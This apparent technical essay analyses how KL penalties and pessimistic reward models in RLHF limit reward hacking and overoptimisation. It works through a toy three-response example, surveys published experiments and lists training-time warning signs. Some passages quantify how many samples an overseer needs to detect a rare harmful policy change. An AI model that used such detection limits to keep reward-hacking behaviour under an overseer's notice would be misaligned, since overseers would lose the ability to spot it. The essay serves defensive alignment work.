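For a single prompt, the log-likelihood ratio of the trained policy to π0 for a response y is r(y)/β − log Z. The best test therefore compares the average proxy score of the sampled responses with β log Z, the value of the RLHF objective at its optimum. At β = 1 in the example, an overseer should attribute a batch of answers to the new policy if their average proxy score exceeds 0.297.

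| β | Nats from π0 | Share of C | Answers needed for a detection error below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0009 | 1.3% | about 6,000 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 4.1% | about 160 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 14.9% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 72% | 2 |

A target detection error probability, such as 10%, determines β only once the number of sampled answers is fixed. An economist has a fixed record, such as 235 quarters of consumption data, but an overseer can sample a trained policy as often as they like. At β = 1, the error probability is 38% after one answer and 6% after twenty, and further sampling can make it arbitrarily small.

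Difficulty of detection also matters for a different reason in RLHF. In economics, a planner should guard against a model that is hard to distinguish from the reference because the record can't rule it out. In RLHF, a policy that is hard to distinguish from π0 may have changed very little, or may have changed in a rare and harmful way that the overseer is likely to miss. Suppose training raises the probability of one dangerous response from one in a million to one in a thousand and changes nothing else of note. The divergence is 0.006 nats, and an overseer would need about 2,300 answers to reduce the detection error to 5%.

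Detecting a change also doesn't show whether it is an improvement. The best test for a change uses only the proxy score, which is high for C whether or not C is harmful.

Developers can instead choose β by its results if they have a better measure of quality than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep over β for a one-billion-parameter model, judged by a gold reward. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The researchers' own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. Their explanation is that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, while their method controls which directions it moves in. Distinguishability from π0 also measures how far the policy has moved.

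Reasoning from economics is still useful for planning oversight. An overseer who reads only 20 answers from each new version would misjudge a policy trained with β = 2 about 28% of the time. That error rate is a good reason to read more answers or to look directly for specific dangerous responses.

### "One coefficient can serve both purposes"

A system can have one KL penalty on its policy and another on its beliefs about the reward. Both coefficients are in units of reward per nat, so setting them equal seems natural and leaves developers with one fewer number to tune. When Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward for RLHF, they use the policy penalty's coefficient, β, for the adversary's penalty too, which fixes the deduction for uncertainty at σ²/(2β) when scores are normally distributed.

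They note that the coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal, though their paper sets them equal for simplicity. They suggest cβ as an alternative coefficient for the adversary, where c sets the amount of pessimism relative to the policy penalty.

The caveat matters because raising β and raising θ have opposite effects on caution. The next table shows how often the trained policy gives C when developers change β and θ together or only one. In every case, the adversary distorts each response's reward separately, as Hahami and colleagues assume.

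| New price | Both prices change | Only β changes (θ = 1) | Only θ changes (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1.15% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 3.5 | 1.58% | 0.55% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.26% | 0.81% | 8.8% |

Raising the shared KL coefficient from 1 to 2 makes C about ten times as common, and more common than it was before training. As the coefficient rises, C's share peaks at about 1.6% and then falls slowly towards the original 1%. A developer who raises the coefficient over this range to control the model more tightly would get more of the doubtful response.

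The middle column also rises, but for a different reason. With θ = 1, the pessimistic reward pushes C below its original share, and a stronger policy penalty pulls it back towards 1%. It never goes above 1% because nothing in that column weakens the adversary.

Tying the coefficients also affects the practical advice. Hahami and colleagues say that averaging an ensemble's scores is nearly optimal when β is large, because all corrections for uncertainty then shrink. They shrink only because the adversary's penalty coefficient, θ, rises with β. If θ stays at 1, C has an effective reward of −2.01 at every β, although a large β makes the policy less responsive to that score.

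In the two-coefficient objective of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the policy penalty represents an agent's limited capacity to deliberate, and the belief penalty represents the agent's limited trust in its model. In RLHF, evidence about the reward model's errors is relevant mainly to θ, and evidence about the reference policy's behaviour mainly to β.

The penalty coefficients β and θ both scale with the reward, so someone who wants to report a single number can report β at a stated ratio θ/β, if they can justify that ratio.

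### "The reference is a best guess that evidence will improve"

In economics, a reference belief is a provisional answer to a factual question. As data accumulate, Bayesian updating moves it towards the truth, if the truth is among the possibilities it allows. RLHF developers also replace their reference from time to time, usually with the latest trained policy. Readers can easily mistake this for the same process, in which each new reference incorporates what the system has learned.

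The algebra encourages that reading:

new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood of the data,

new reference policy ∝ old reference policy × exp(r/β).

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats finding a good policy as literally a problem of inference. He introduces an imaginary observation that an action was "optimal", gives it a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward, and infers which actions the agent probably took given that they were optimal. This is useful for designing algorithms, but nobody has actually observed that the action was good, only that it has a high reward.

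Resetting the reference therefore counts the same evidence again. Two rounds at β = 1 bring the share of C to 72%, and four rounds bring it to 99.6%, even though the proxy's score for C is no more reliable in the fourth round than in the first.

Two answers against C from a judge who can see the harm are real evidence, and they raise the probability that the proxy is wrong from 5% to 79%. Updating the belief twice therefore counts heavily against C, whereas C becomes the usual answer after two rounds of resetting the policy.

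A reference policy also has no fact to converge on. In the model of Grau-Moya and colleagues, observations update the belief about the environment but not the reference policy, which is an input that no observation could show to be true or false.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat the choice of reference as a choice of objective, because resetting it after every round in effect optimises the reward without regularisation. They found that resetting improved results on test problems similar to the training problems, but note that stronger regularisation is known to reduce forgetting on other tasks.

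Their training did involve learning from evidence, but in a different way. In each round, the current policies produced new solutions to mathematics problems, and the training labels came from checking the final answers, which gave new information about which solutions worked. If the labels had come from a fixed reward model with a blind spot, more rounds would have produced more samples without correcting the blind spot.

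Developers can still use evidence to choose a better reference policy, by auditing several candidates for rare failures and starting from the one that does best. The audit requires judgements about the candidates' behaviour from a source other than the reward that trained them.

### "Tilting whole trajectories is harmless"

Robust control often tilts entire histories, which is appropriate there because the imagined adversary controls every random event. RLHF also tilts entire responses, token by token. It seems a small step to do the same for an agent that acts in the world, by multiplying the probability of each trajectory (the full record of a run, including what the environment did) by exp(total reward/β).

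In a random environment, this step treats luck as choice. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The tilt over trajectories values the gamble at

log(0.99 + 0.01·e¹⁰) = 5.40,

although its expected reward is 0.1. In effect, the formula lets the agent raise its chance of winning from 1% to 99.6% by paying 4.56 nats. The agent can choose whether to gamble, but it can't choose to win.

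| Option | Expected reward | Value if the tilt covers whole trajectories | Value if it covers only actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 1% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 5.40 | 0.1 |
| A coin toss between 2 and −1,000 | −499 | 1.31 | −499 |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. The exponential of −1,000 is practically zero, so the disaster barely affects the result, and the formula ranks the coin toss above the sure reward.

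If the reference policy picks the sure reward and the 1% gamble equally often, tilting whole trajectories makes the agent gamble 98.8% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.11. Tilting only the actions makes it gamble 29% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.74. The correct method averages over the environment's randomness before applying the exponential.

Levine derives the general result and warns that such policies can lead to disastrous outcomes. To prevent this, he fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning for economists, noting that exact inference overweights unlikely but favourable transitions.

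#### Learning from successful runs

The same error can arise without any exponential. Some methods train a model to predict the next action in runs that achieved a given total reward, and then condition it on a high reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed an environment with two gambles and one safe action that always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the recorded runs with a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took that gamble. A model that imitates those runs gets an average reward of −0.17, and more data will not help, because the runs in which the gamble failed are missing from the set it imitates.

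In their experiments, a model conditioned on high reward averaged −0.02 on this task, where the best possible average is 1.0. Their own method reached 1.0. It groups runs by features that carry no information about luck, then conditions on each group's average reward.

Imitating success does not always have this effect. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if success is pass or fail, and passing is what the designers want, then imitating the actions in successful runs never lowers the success rate. The resulting policy multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success, which already averages over luck. Improvement can be very slow. For example, with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

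Designers run into trouble when they count only exceptionally high scores as success. In Russo's example, there are 99 volatile options with an average reward of 0.5 and one reliable option with an average of 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable option, but extreme thresholds favour the volatile ones because they occasionally score higher.

Best-of-n selection has the same weakness. When scores are noisy, choosing the best of more runs favors lucky runs more strongly. Suppose the agent chooses the sure 1 and the 1% chance of 10 equally often. If developers keep the best of every 4 runs, about 8% of the runs they keep are gambles. If they keep the best of every 1,000, that share rises to about 99%.

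#### Text generation and tools

These problems do not arise in ordinary text generation, because the model itself produces every random event in the trajectory. So the divergence between trajectory distributions equals the divergence between policies, and tilting either one gives the same result.

An agent that calls a search engine or talks to a user loses this protection. Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to an extra term that appears when they extend direct preference optimisation to runs with several tool calls. The term measures how lucky the agent was with the tool's replies, as the sum over all replies of the value of the state the agent reached minus the value it could have expected before the reply.

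If each tool reply follows entirely from what the model wrote, as when an interpreter runs its code, the term is zero and the simple loss is valid. If replies are random, the loss attributes the effects of chance to the agent's actions, and Xiong and colleagues say minimising it can't lead to the optimal policy. They suggest estimating the missing term with a separate value network. Training that maximises average reward over real runs, with a KL penalty on the model's own tokens only, does not have this problem.

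Luck can also influence an agent through its memory, and no change to a KL penalty would fix that. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had language models write lessons from a previous run in which one of two tools was known to be more reliable. After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% for models that read something irrelevant. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, so the pattern differs from the optimism of a trajectory tilt.

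### The economics that does match

Some economists who study decision-making with limited resources apply KL divergence to the decision-maker's own choices, rather than to an adversary's as in robust control. Gottwald and Braun discuss the two approaches alongside each other.

The closest match to RLHF is the theory of control costs by Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull. A person starts with a default way of acting and is penalized for departing from it. If the penalty is β per nat, the best policy is the default tilted by exp(utility/β), exactly as in RLHF. Ortega and Braun motivate such penalties with the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee, which a predator would eat before it could examine every possible path.

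The control-cost model matches RLHF in its formula, the direction of the tilt and who does the choosing, but not in the purpose of the penalty. In economics, a control cost is a real burden and the utility is what the person actually wants, so lowering the control cost always leaves that person at least as well off. In RLHF, designers add the penalty deliberately because they distrust the proxy reward. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 in the three-response example raises true utility from 0.63 to 2.28 if the proxy is right, but lowers it from −0.56 to −3.48 if the proxy is wrong.

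Rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims began, charges for information instead. A person doesn't know which state the world is in and can find out more before choosing, at a price per nat. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that the best choice probabilities again have the tilted form,

probability of y in state s ∝ p̄(y)·exp(u(y,s)/price).

Here p̄ looks like a reference policy, but it is the average of the person's own choices over all states. This default is therefore not supplied in advance and has to be found together with the choices. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), which allows a wider class of information costs, computes a default of this kind by repeated substitution until it equals the average choice.

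In the three-response example, with a weight of 1 on information, rational inattention gives a very different policy from RLHF. A is never chosen, because B is always better. The default gives C 94% of the time, since C is probably the best response. The chooser acquires 0.16 nats of information about whether the proxy is right, and so gives C 99.2% of the time when the proxy is right and only 4% when it is wrong. The policy trained by RLHF with β = 1 diverges from its reference by 0.333 nats, about twice as much, but that divergence reflects a change in behaviour and no information about the reward, since the policy gives C 14.9% of the time whether the proxy is right or wrong.

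## Choosing and combining penalties for a given risk

Each kind of reference protects against a different mistake, so a developer choosing a KL penalty should first identify the mistake the system must withstand. The developer should then pick the reference that protects against it, set the penalty's coefficient using only evidence about that mistake, and finally check that the guarantee's assumptions hold.

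| Feared error | Penalty that addresses it | Evidence that sets the coefficient | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of the environment is wrong | KL around a belief about the environment | Records of how the environment has behaved | The truth lies within a stated distance of the belief |
| The reward is wrong in ways that designers can list | KL around a belief over reward functions | Judgements of responses on which the candidate rewards differ | The list includes the true reward |
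| The system does unfamiliar things that nobody has assessed | KL around the reference policy | Audits of the reference policy's rare failures | A small measured divergence, and rare failures of known severity |
| The starting behaviour is bad | None | | |

No KL penalty helps with bad starting behaviour, and a penalty around π0 helps to preserve it. If A were harmful and the reward model did not reflect this, increasing β from 1 to 2 would raise A's share from 67% to 82%. The remedy is a better reference policy or a corrected reward.

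Most systems face several of these errors and so need a separate coefficient for each penalty, as in the two-coefficient objective of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Designers can set β by deciding how low true utility may fall, finding the divergence at which the floor reaches that level, and raising β until the measured divergence stays below that value. In the three-response example, designers who can tolerate an average of −0.79 can allow a divergence of 0.333 nats, which is what training with β = 1 produces. They can set θ using detection error probabilities, which don't involve β and supported a value of about 5 for the belief about C.

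### Both penalties in the three-response example

Training on effective rewards with the usual penalty around π0 combines the two kinds of protection. At θ = 1, the rewards for A and B stay at 0 and 1, while the reward for C drops from 3 to −2.01. With β = 1, tilting π0 by these rewards gives weights of 0.900, 0.245 and 0.0013. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the shares in the second row below.

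| Training | Shares of A, B and C | Nats from π0 | True utility if the proxy is right | True utility if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy penalty alone, β = 1 | 0.669, 0.182, 0.149 | 0.333 | 0.63 | −0.56 |
| Both penalties, θ = β = 1 | 0.785, 0.213, 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Both penalties, θ = 5, β = 1 | 0.734, 0.200, 0.066 | 0.135 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Both, θ = β = 1, but q gives "wrong" only 0.0001 | 0.693, 0.188, 0.119 | 0.253 | 0.55 | −0.41 |

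With both coefficients at 1, the policy does almost equally well whether or not the proxy is right. No value of β achieves this alone. If the proxy is wrong, a policy penalty by itself can't raise true utility above its pre-training value of 0.04, because every step towards higher proxy reward increases C by a larger factor than it increases B.

This caution lowers utility from 0.63 to 0.22 when the proxy is right. Under the designers' belief q, expected utility falls from 0.57 to 0.22, so designers who trust q completely should not add the belief penalty. The penalty raises expected utility only if the probability that the proxy is wrong exceeds 35%. At that probability, C has the same expected utility as the mixture of A and B that replaces it. The threshold is the same at every θ because the belief penalty changes C's share but not the ratio of A to B.

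The belief penalty also raises A's share from 67% to 79%. If A is the response with the undiscovered fault, protecting against C has made the system worse.

The last row of the table shows how the combination fails. The formula, the coefficients and the real danger are unchanged, but the designers now think there is only one chance in 10,000 that the proxy is wrong. C's effective reward rises back to 2.74 and its share to 12%, not far below the 15% it has without a belief penalty.

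| Probability of "wrong" under q | Share of C, with θ = β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% |
| 0.001 | 4.2% |
| 0.0001 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 14.9% |

Lowering θ to about 0.32 would restore the original protection, but designers who hold that belief have no reason to. The policy penalty still works when the belief is bad, which is the main argument for keeping it. Raising β to 2 cuts C's share from 12% to 3.6%. Capping the reward also reduces C's share, and neither method requires designers to suspect C in particular. If they cap every score at 1 and train with β = 1 and no belief penalty, C's share is 2.3%, and true utility is 0.28 if the proxy is right and 0.09 if it is wrong.

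### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Designers usually replace a number like 0.05 with the disagreement among an ensemble's reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) varied this protection and the KL penalty together in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

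They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the last two rules, which are pessimistic, showed no overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. Averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which significantly lowered the final gold score. So using either protection meant the other could be weaker, as the three-response example would suggest.

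These experiments also show that the two coefficients can differ widely. One set of runs used a β of 0.01 and a variance weight of 0.1, which corresponds to θ = 5 if scores are normally distributed. If Coste and colleagues had set θ equal to β, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity, the variance weight would have been 50, or 500 times as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for errors that all members of an ensemble share. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning.

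On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Varying the pretraining also produced better ensembles. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the best-of-n choices of a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one that varied in pretraining reached 90%.

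None of this removed the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both with the whole ensemble and with three of its individual members. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source. In each case all the reward models gave the change higher scores, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

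Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble whose members share an error is a practical example of a belief that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.0001.

### Pessimistic rewards since 2025

More recent methods try to build caution into the reward without relying on disagreement. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a reward model against an opponent that picks the best of n responses under the current scores. The reward model learns to lower the scores of the opponent's picks relative to responses from a reference policy, but is penalized for contradicting the recorded preferences. This is close to the game of Liu and colleagues, but has no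 KL penalty around π0.

On the same Reddit summarisation task, best-of-n sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward and 39.2% with the pessimistic reward. Xu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, which they take as evidence that a KL penalty can be needlessly restrictive. Their theorem compares the result only with policies that the preference data cover, so it offers little reassurance about a response like C if nobody has compared it with anything. They also trained with PPO, which, as Gao and colleagues point out, implicitly penalises moving away from a recent version of the policy even without a KL penalty. This slows the drift from the original policy.

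In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower a response's score when it looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from the reward. The error is large for responses unlike those in training. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that sampled up to 512 answers per question. The table shows accuracy at 512 samples, with a predictor trained only on the first set of questions.

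| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Unfamiliarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, then declined. The strength of the penalty mattered, but it didn't need precise tuning. In a separate sweep, final accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on unfamiliarity, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8.

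The right-hand column suggests that this method belongs with reference policies more than with reference rewards. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model lowers the score by less than one point on school mathematics and raises it on the other two sets. The predictor measures distance from the model's usual answers, as represented by the reward model's features. The method therefore protects against strange answers, but would not protect against a familiar kind of answer that the reward model overrates. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer that the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line.

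Ensembles have done worse in recent comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and plain PPO with one reward model reached a peak gold improvement of 1.20, compared with 1.00 for an ensemble with a variance penalty and 0.94 for an ensemble average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter policy, a variance-penalised ensemble of three reward models had a win rate of about 6%, compared with 60% for the paper's own method. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help.

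These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues measured the gold score at the end of training, where an ensemble helps by preventing the late decline, while Wang and colleagues measured it at the peak, before most of the decline. Coste and colleagues also found a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four members. Both recent comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and the strength of each penalty can determine the outcome. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids part of this problem by tuning the strength of every method at every model size.

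Developers have mostly stayed with the older KL penalty around a reference policy. Lambert describes it as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, and notes that many alternatives appear in one generation of models and vanish in the next. Most of the policies in these experiments had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so their penalty coefficients are a poor guide to larger systems. It is safer to rely on the recurring pattern, in which uncertainty about the reward helps only where the method can detect it.

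### What to measure during training

A coefficient chosen in advance is a guess about how training will go. The following measurements test that guess.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the original reference policy, in nats per response and for each prompt | A few prompts lie far above the average, or the total keeps growing after the reference is reset | The floor on true utility has become too low to be useful on those prompts |
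| Proxy scores on large samples from the reference policy | The highest score rises by bigger steps each time the sample grows tenfold | The reward may be heavy-tailed, so a KL penalty may not limit it |
| Disagreement among reward models on the highest-scoring responses | Disagreement grows as training proceeds | The policy is moving to where the reward models extrapolate |
| Length, format and similar features of responses | Values fall far outside the range in the preference data | The reward models may share an error |
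| True utility on a checked sample | The proxy reward rises while checked utility stalls or falls | Overoptimisation has begun |

The KL figure depends on the estimator, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log-ratio, because the plain log-ratio can be negative in a small sample. Their estimator gives 0.62 nats when applied to whole responses in the three-response example at β = 1, where the true divergence is 0.333.

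A correct KL figure can also limit how much the proxy overrates the policy, if designers know the proxy's errors under π0. Wang and colleagues derive such a bound from the variational identity. In the example, the proxy overrates C by 8 points, and C has a reference probability of 1%. The proxy can therefore overrate a policy 0.333 nats from π0 by at most 1.35 points on average, and the actual figure is 1.19. Wang and colleagues estimate the errors from a small pilot, but a pilot of 100 responses would have a 37% chance of containing no C.

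The tail of the reward matters because a KL penalty fails at any β when the errors are heavy-tailed. For an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t/s), the highest of n scores is around s·log n, so each tenfold increase in the sample adds about 2.3·s. The penalised objective then has a maximum only if β is greater than s. Designers who see the top score rise by 0.5 with each tenfold increase can estimate s at about 0.22 and should keep β well above that. If the rise gets larger with each tenfold increase, capping the reward is safer than raising β. Very low scores can cause the same problem when designers calculate an effective reward, and for that case Hahami and colleagues suggest replacing the exponential formula with a measure based on the worst few per cent of scores.

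Designers should give reward models a common zero point before comparing their scores. Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, so two models with identical preferences can differ by a constant on every response to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the lowest or median score meaningless, and they add a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero. Once scores are centred, growing disagreement between models is informative. In experiments with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance within their ensembles grew by a factor of about 2.5 when training maximised the average score, but by only about 20% when it penalised the variance.

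Low disagreement is much weaker evidence because of the shared errors. Miao and colleagues offer a check that needs only one reward model. They measure each response using the same distance that their training method penalises, and flag it if fewer than 1% of the fine-tuned model's responses would be that far out. If training has changed nothing important, about 1% of responses should be flagged. They treat a rising share as a sign of worsening reward hacking and use it to tune coefficients and decide when to stop training.

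Checking true utility requires an evaluator whose errors differ from the proxy's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a separate language model not trained on that data. Evaluation with the separate model revealed more reward hacking.

How judges choose which responses to read also matters. In the example, the policy trained with β = 1 gives C so often that 19 random responses have a 95% chance of including it. With both penalties applied at θ = β = 1, reaching the same chance takes about 2,600 responses. Judges can find C much faster by reading the responses with the highest proxy scores first, since C always scores highest. They still need some random samples, because this method would miss a harmful response with an ordinary score.
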